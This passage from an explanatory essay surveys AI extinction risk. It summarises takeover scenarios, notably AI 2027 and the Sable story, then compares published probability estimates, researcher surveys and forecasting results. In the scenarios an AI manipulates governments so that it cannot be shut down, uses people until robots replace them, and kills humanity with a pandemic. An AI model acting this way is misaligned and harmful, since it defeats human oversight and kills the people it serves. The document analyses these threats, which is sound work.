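The two best-known scenarios combine these routes, and in both the AI gains control and builds machines before the last people die. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has two endings. In the one where everyone dies, the United States is racing China to develop AI and doesn't slow down. Its AI uses superhuman planning and persuasion to make its deployment go smoothly. The AI's remaining opponents lose credibility, and the government falls too far under its influence to shut it down. The country then uses the AI to industrialise quickly and build robots. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon,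 continues to industrialise and launches probes to colonise space.

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) quotes a more detailed scenario. For about three months, the AI builds around people, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it finds people too much of an obstacle and attacks. Most die within hours, and drones kill the few left in bunkers and submarines. Being spread out gives people little protection because the AI already has machines all over the world.

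In the story, the AI attacks early in the industrial expansion, when the land people occupy is still a noticeable share of what it could use. Even so, the AI would have to put very little weight on human lives to attack.

Buterin thinks that biological extinction is "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes, because people would have powerful AI to defend them. In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replies that in this ending humanity never works out how to make AIs loyal to it. If he is right, defensive AIs would not help. Buterin's objection is stronger if some AIs are aligned, since they could help people detect an outbreak, develop treatments and protect themselves. That might not stop a takeover, but it could leave enough survivors to prevent extinction.

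Mass death begins earlier in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, because the fictional AI Sable starts a pandemic while it still needs human workers. The pandemic comes in several waves, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by AI in Context, which made a video version of the story. The pandemic doesn't kill everyone, and the shortage of workers gives the survivors a reason to hand more of the economy over to AI. They die only after Sable has built technology that can run without people.

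In *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against fixating on one story, even if each choice in it seems plausible. A story that depended on ten choices, each 80 per cent likely, would come true only about one time in ten. The order of events is easier to predict than the details, because an AI with long-term plans needs people until it has something to replace them.

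Soares therefore thinks the point of no return comes when robots can build power plants, factories and more robots. People might build such robots without any AI plotting to acquire them. Another RAND paper warns that a software update could give a hostile AI millions of robot bodies. But Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his schedule for selling Optimus, his humanoid robot, to consumers, and Optimus robots have not started building more Optimus robots.

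## How likely extinction is thought to be

Published estimates of the risk from AI refer to different outcomes and periods. Some give the probability that AI kills everyone, and others the probability that it seizes power or ruins humanity's prospects in some other way. Some give the probability of what would follow if a takeover had already happened. The periods range from the next three years to the whole future, so two people can both say "10 per cent" and mean very different things.

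All of these figures are judgements. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate this risk.

### How many people a takeover would kill

In Redwood Research's notes on fatalities from AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt assumes that a takeover has already happened. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. If they did, he allows a 15 per cent chance that it would not be enough. This gives a 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent, chance that the motivation exists and is enough. After a small adjustment for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he concludes that there is a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people and a 15 per cent chance that it would kill everyone.

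Two other causes bring his estimate of extinction to about 25 per cent.

| Cause of extinction, given a takeover | Probability |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% |

In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. On average across all cases, he therefore expects about half of everyone alive to die (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). He counts a takeover as causing extinction only if everyone dies as a result within 300 years. People who chose to live on as uploads would not count as dead.

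The result depends mostly on the 85 per cent figure. One reader of the notes estimated at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to spare people, mostly because it might trade with aliens. Greenblatt thinks that an AI with no such reason would kill everyone as a by-product of expansion. If both are right and the AI wanted to expand, expansion alone would make extinction about 85 to 90 per cent likely.

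John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant, kept as if in a zoo. He doubts that an AI could kill billions through careless expansion and leave the rest alone, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and the AI would then either lose or kill them all. He compares the range of outcomes to that of airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

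The comparison is weaker than the argument about resistance, because an AI that still needed workers, or wanted to keep some people, could choose to stop halfway, while a crashing aircraft can't.

Levin's 29 per cent is an overall chance of extinction or near-extinction, whereas Greenblatt's 25 per cent is the chance of extinction if there is a takeover. Levin also says that about 89 per cent of people would die on average in a takeover. That fits his other figures if takeovers make up the 37 per cent of cases in which more than 1 per cent of people die. Extinction or near-extinction would then follow about 78 per cent of takeovers, about three times Greenblatt's figure. Combining a 37 per cent chance of takeover with Greenblatt's 25 per cent instead gives an overall chance of extinction of about 9 per cent.

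Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligence. In September 2026 Soares called the death of literally everyone "the most likely outcome", according to Scripps News. Yudkowsky rejects putting a percentage on the likelihood of extinction, according to the International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

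### The dispute over multiplying steps

Greenblatt's estimate assumes that a takeover has already happened. To include the chance of a takeover, people usually break the risk into steps and multiply their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 to estimate the probability that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each figure below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

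| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and acts becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
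| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, the figure that *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives. Modest increases can double the product, which passes 10 per cent if the first five probabilities rise to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent.

Reviewers who used the same six steps gave estimates ranging from 0.00002 per cent (Thorstad) to more than 77 per cent (Soares). Breaking the question into steps therefore did little to bring their estimates closer together, though it showed which steps they disagreed about. None of the six steps requires anyone to die, so these are estimates of existential catastrophe, not extinction.

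One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book used a similar method against its conclusion by listing five ways in which humanity might escape. Perhaps nobody builds superintelligent agents (10 per cent). Perhaps ordinary training makes them safe enough (70 per cent), or better alignment methods do (70 per cent). Perhaps a near miss persuades people to stop (60 per cent), or perhaps the AI simply can't defeat humanity (20 per cent). The chance that every escape fails is

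0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6 per cent.

This is the critic's probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. If a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, as Greenblatt thinks, the probability of extinction would be about 0.65 per cent.

Yudkowsky calls this style of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six hurdles and assumed a 50 per cent chance of clearing each. But a candidate who clears the first few hurdles is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should go up.

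The same thing can happen with alignment. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that alignment is very hard and any method fails 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise, each method fails 10 per cent of the time. Before anyone has tried, each method has a 30 per cent chance of failing, as in the critic's chain. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably very hard, and the chance that better methods also fail rises to 70 per cent. Replacing the critic's second 30 per cent with 70 per cent raises the result from 2.6 to about 6 per cent.

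The critic did say that each figure assumed the earlier ways of escaping extinction had failed, so the method is sound in principle. It is hard to apply, though, because few people fully imagine a world in which the first three have already failed.

Listing ways AI could cause a catastrophe, instead of ways to escape one, raises the estimate. If there are five independent ways, each with a 15 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening is 56 per cent. So a long list of escapes that must all fail is poor evidence that the risk is tiny. It is better evidence against near-certainty, because anyone 95 per cent sure that all five escapes will fail must be about 99 per cent sure, on average, that each will fail if the previous ones have.

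### Estimates from past cases

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff takes another approach and looks at how often comparable events have ended badly. The comparisons include inventions that people feared, known threats such as asteroids, and the arrival of a species much more intelligent than the others.

For inventions, the method uses a standard statistical rule for events that have never happened. If *n* feared inventions have not caused extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1), which is 4.5 per cent for ten inventions and 0.5 per cent for 100. The estimate depends on which inventions count as feared. The record is also biased, because people could only be alive to examine it if none of those inventions had caused extinction.

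Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the comparisons are combined, with averages from 0.03 to 4 per cent. The estimates for AI control over the resources that humans now hold run from 5 to 60 per cent. The large gap between the two is probably the most useful result, and it reflects human history, in which people have taken over far more of the world than they have emptied of other species.

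### Surveys of AI researchers

The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading venues also asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Excluding the most extreme tenth, answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

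The organisers asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. This time the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. A quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less, and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes this spread as a sign that the field can't agree on anything.

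Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the organisers think that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The answers also predate the past two years of progress, and small changes in the wording of a question affected them greatly. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give the same chance to every occupation being automatable until 2098.

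The 10 per cent covers both human extinction and AI permanently taking charge, but people often report it as a probability of death. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes it as the median view that "this technology kills us all". A researcher who was sure that nobody would die, but thought it 10 per cent likely that AI would permanently take charge, would also answer 10 per cent. Nobody knows how the respondents divided their figures between the two outcomes.

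Groups that choose to discuss the subject give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One of them put extinction itself below 10 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent among the audience at a Harvard debate, on a question similar to the one researchers answered.

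Language models now give about the same figure as the researchers. Kauk asked 241 models in November 2026, and their median answer was 10 per cent, with far less variation than among people. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published polls, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### Forecasters and their record

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in the same Scripps News report that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Extinction forecasts do badly by that standard, since nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one. But researchers can ask the same people to forecast nearer events and check how accurate they are.

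The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They gave probabilities, argued with each other and revised their answers. The median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 per cent for experts and 2 per cent for superforecasters. As a crude estimate, the experts' two medians suggest that they expected about one in four such catastrophes to cause extinction.

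By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had on average given a 9.7 per cent chance to the AI advances that happened, and experts 24.6 per cent.

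That is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figure, to the extent that it depended on slow AI progress. It doesn't confirm the experts' higher one, because someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will kill people. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42 per cent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement.

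The institute's newer panel answered similar questions in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by the end of it. The overall medians come from a Bloomberg article summarised in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, and the conditional medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

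| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Such a catastrophe would kill at least 830 million people but could leave more than seven billion alive, so the probability of sudden extinction must be lower than these figures. A slow extinction over centuries might not count as such a catastrophe. In the "rapid" progress scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Since June, the evidence has moved towards that scenario for cognitive work, but much less so for robots.

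Estimates are much higher when less severe events count as catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the risk of various catastrophic harms within five years. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent, counting mass casualties or losses above $100 billion as catastrophic. The forecasting panel's experts gave a 0.3 per cent chance to a far deadlier event over a similar period.

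Discussion hasn't done much to close the gap. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people who disagreed about the risk work together to find the questions most likely to change their minds. Afterwards, the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

They may disagree mainly about cause and effect. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning in podcast interviews and compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and mechanisms, such as how quickly AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and rarely about present facts. Most speakers left some premises unsaid, so the method relies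 on guesses about them, but the result is consistent with the disagreement between Greenblatt and his reader, who agreed on most of the arithmetic and differed about one cause.

### What individual figures refer to

The most quoted figure of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September he wrote, speaking for himself, that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He also said that the risk from current models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) misstates the period as "this decade", which would leave little more than four years.

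Other people's figures, several of them collected in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), come with different conditions.

| Person | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, with no date |
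| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a figure from Amodei that could include a disaster most people survived. Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

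Christiano has separated these questions most carefully. In 2023 he gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance that most humans would die because of one. He gave a further 9 per cent chance that most humans would die in some other way around the time powerful AI arrived, such as in a more destructive war. He also gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, which included permanent dystopias and unwise commitments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists this broader figure straight after a sentence about extinction risk, next to Yudkowsky's "more than 95 per cent", though it includes a warning that people define "doom" differently.

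His warnings have since become more urgent. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Both statements are about loss of control rather than extinction, and in his 2023 figures a takeover had about an even chance of killing most people.
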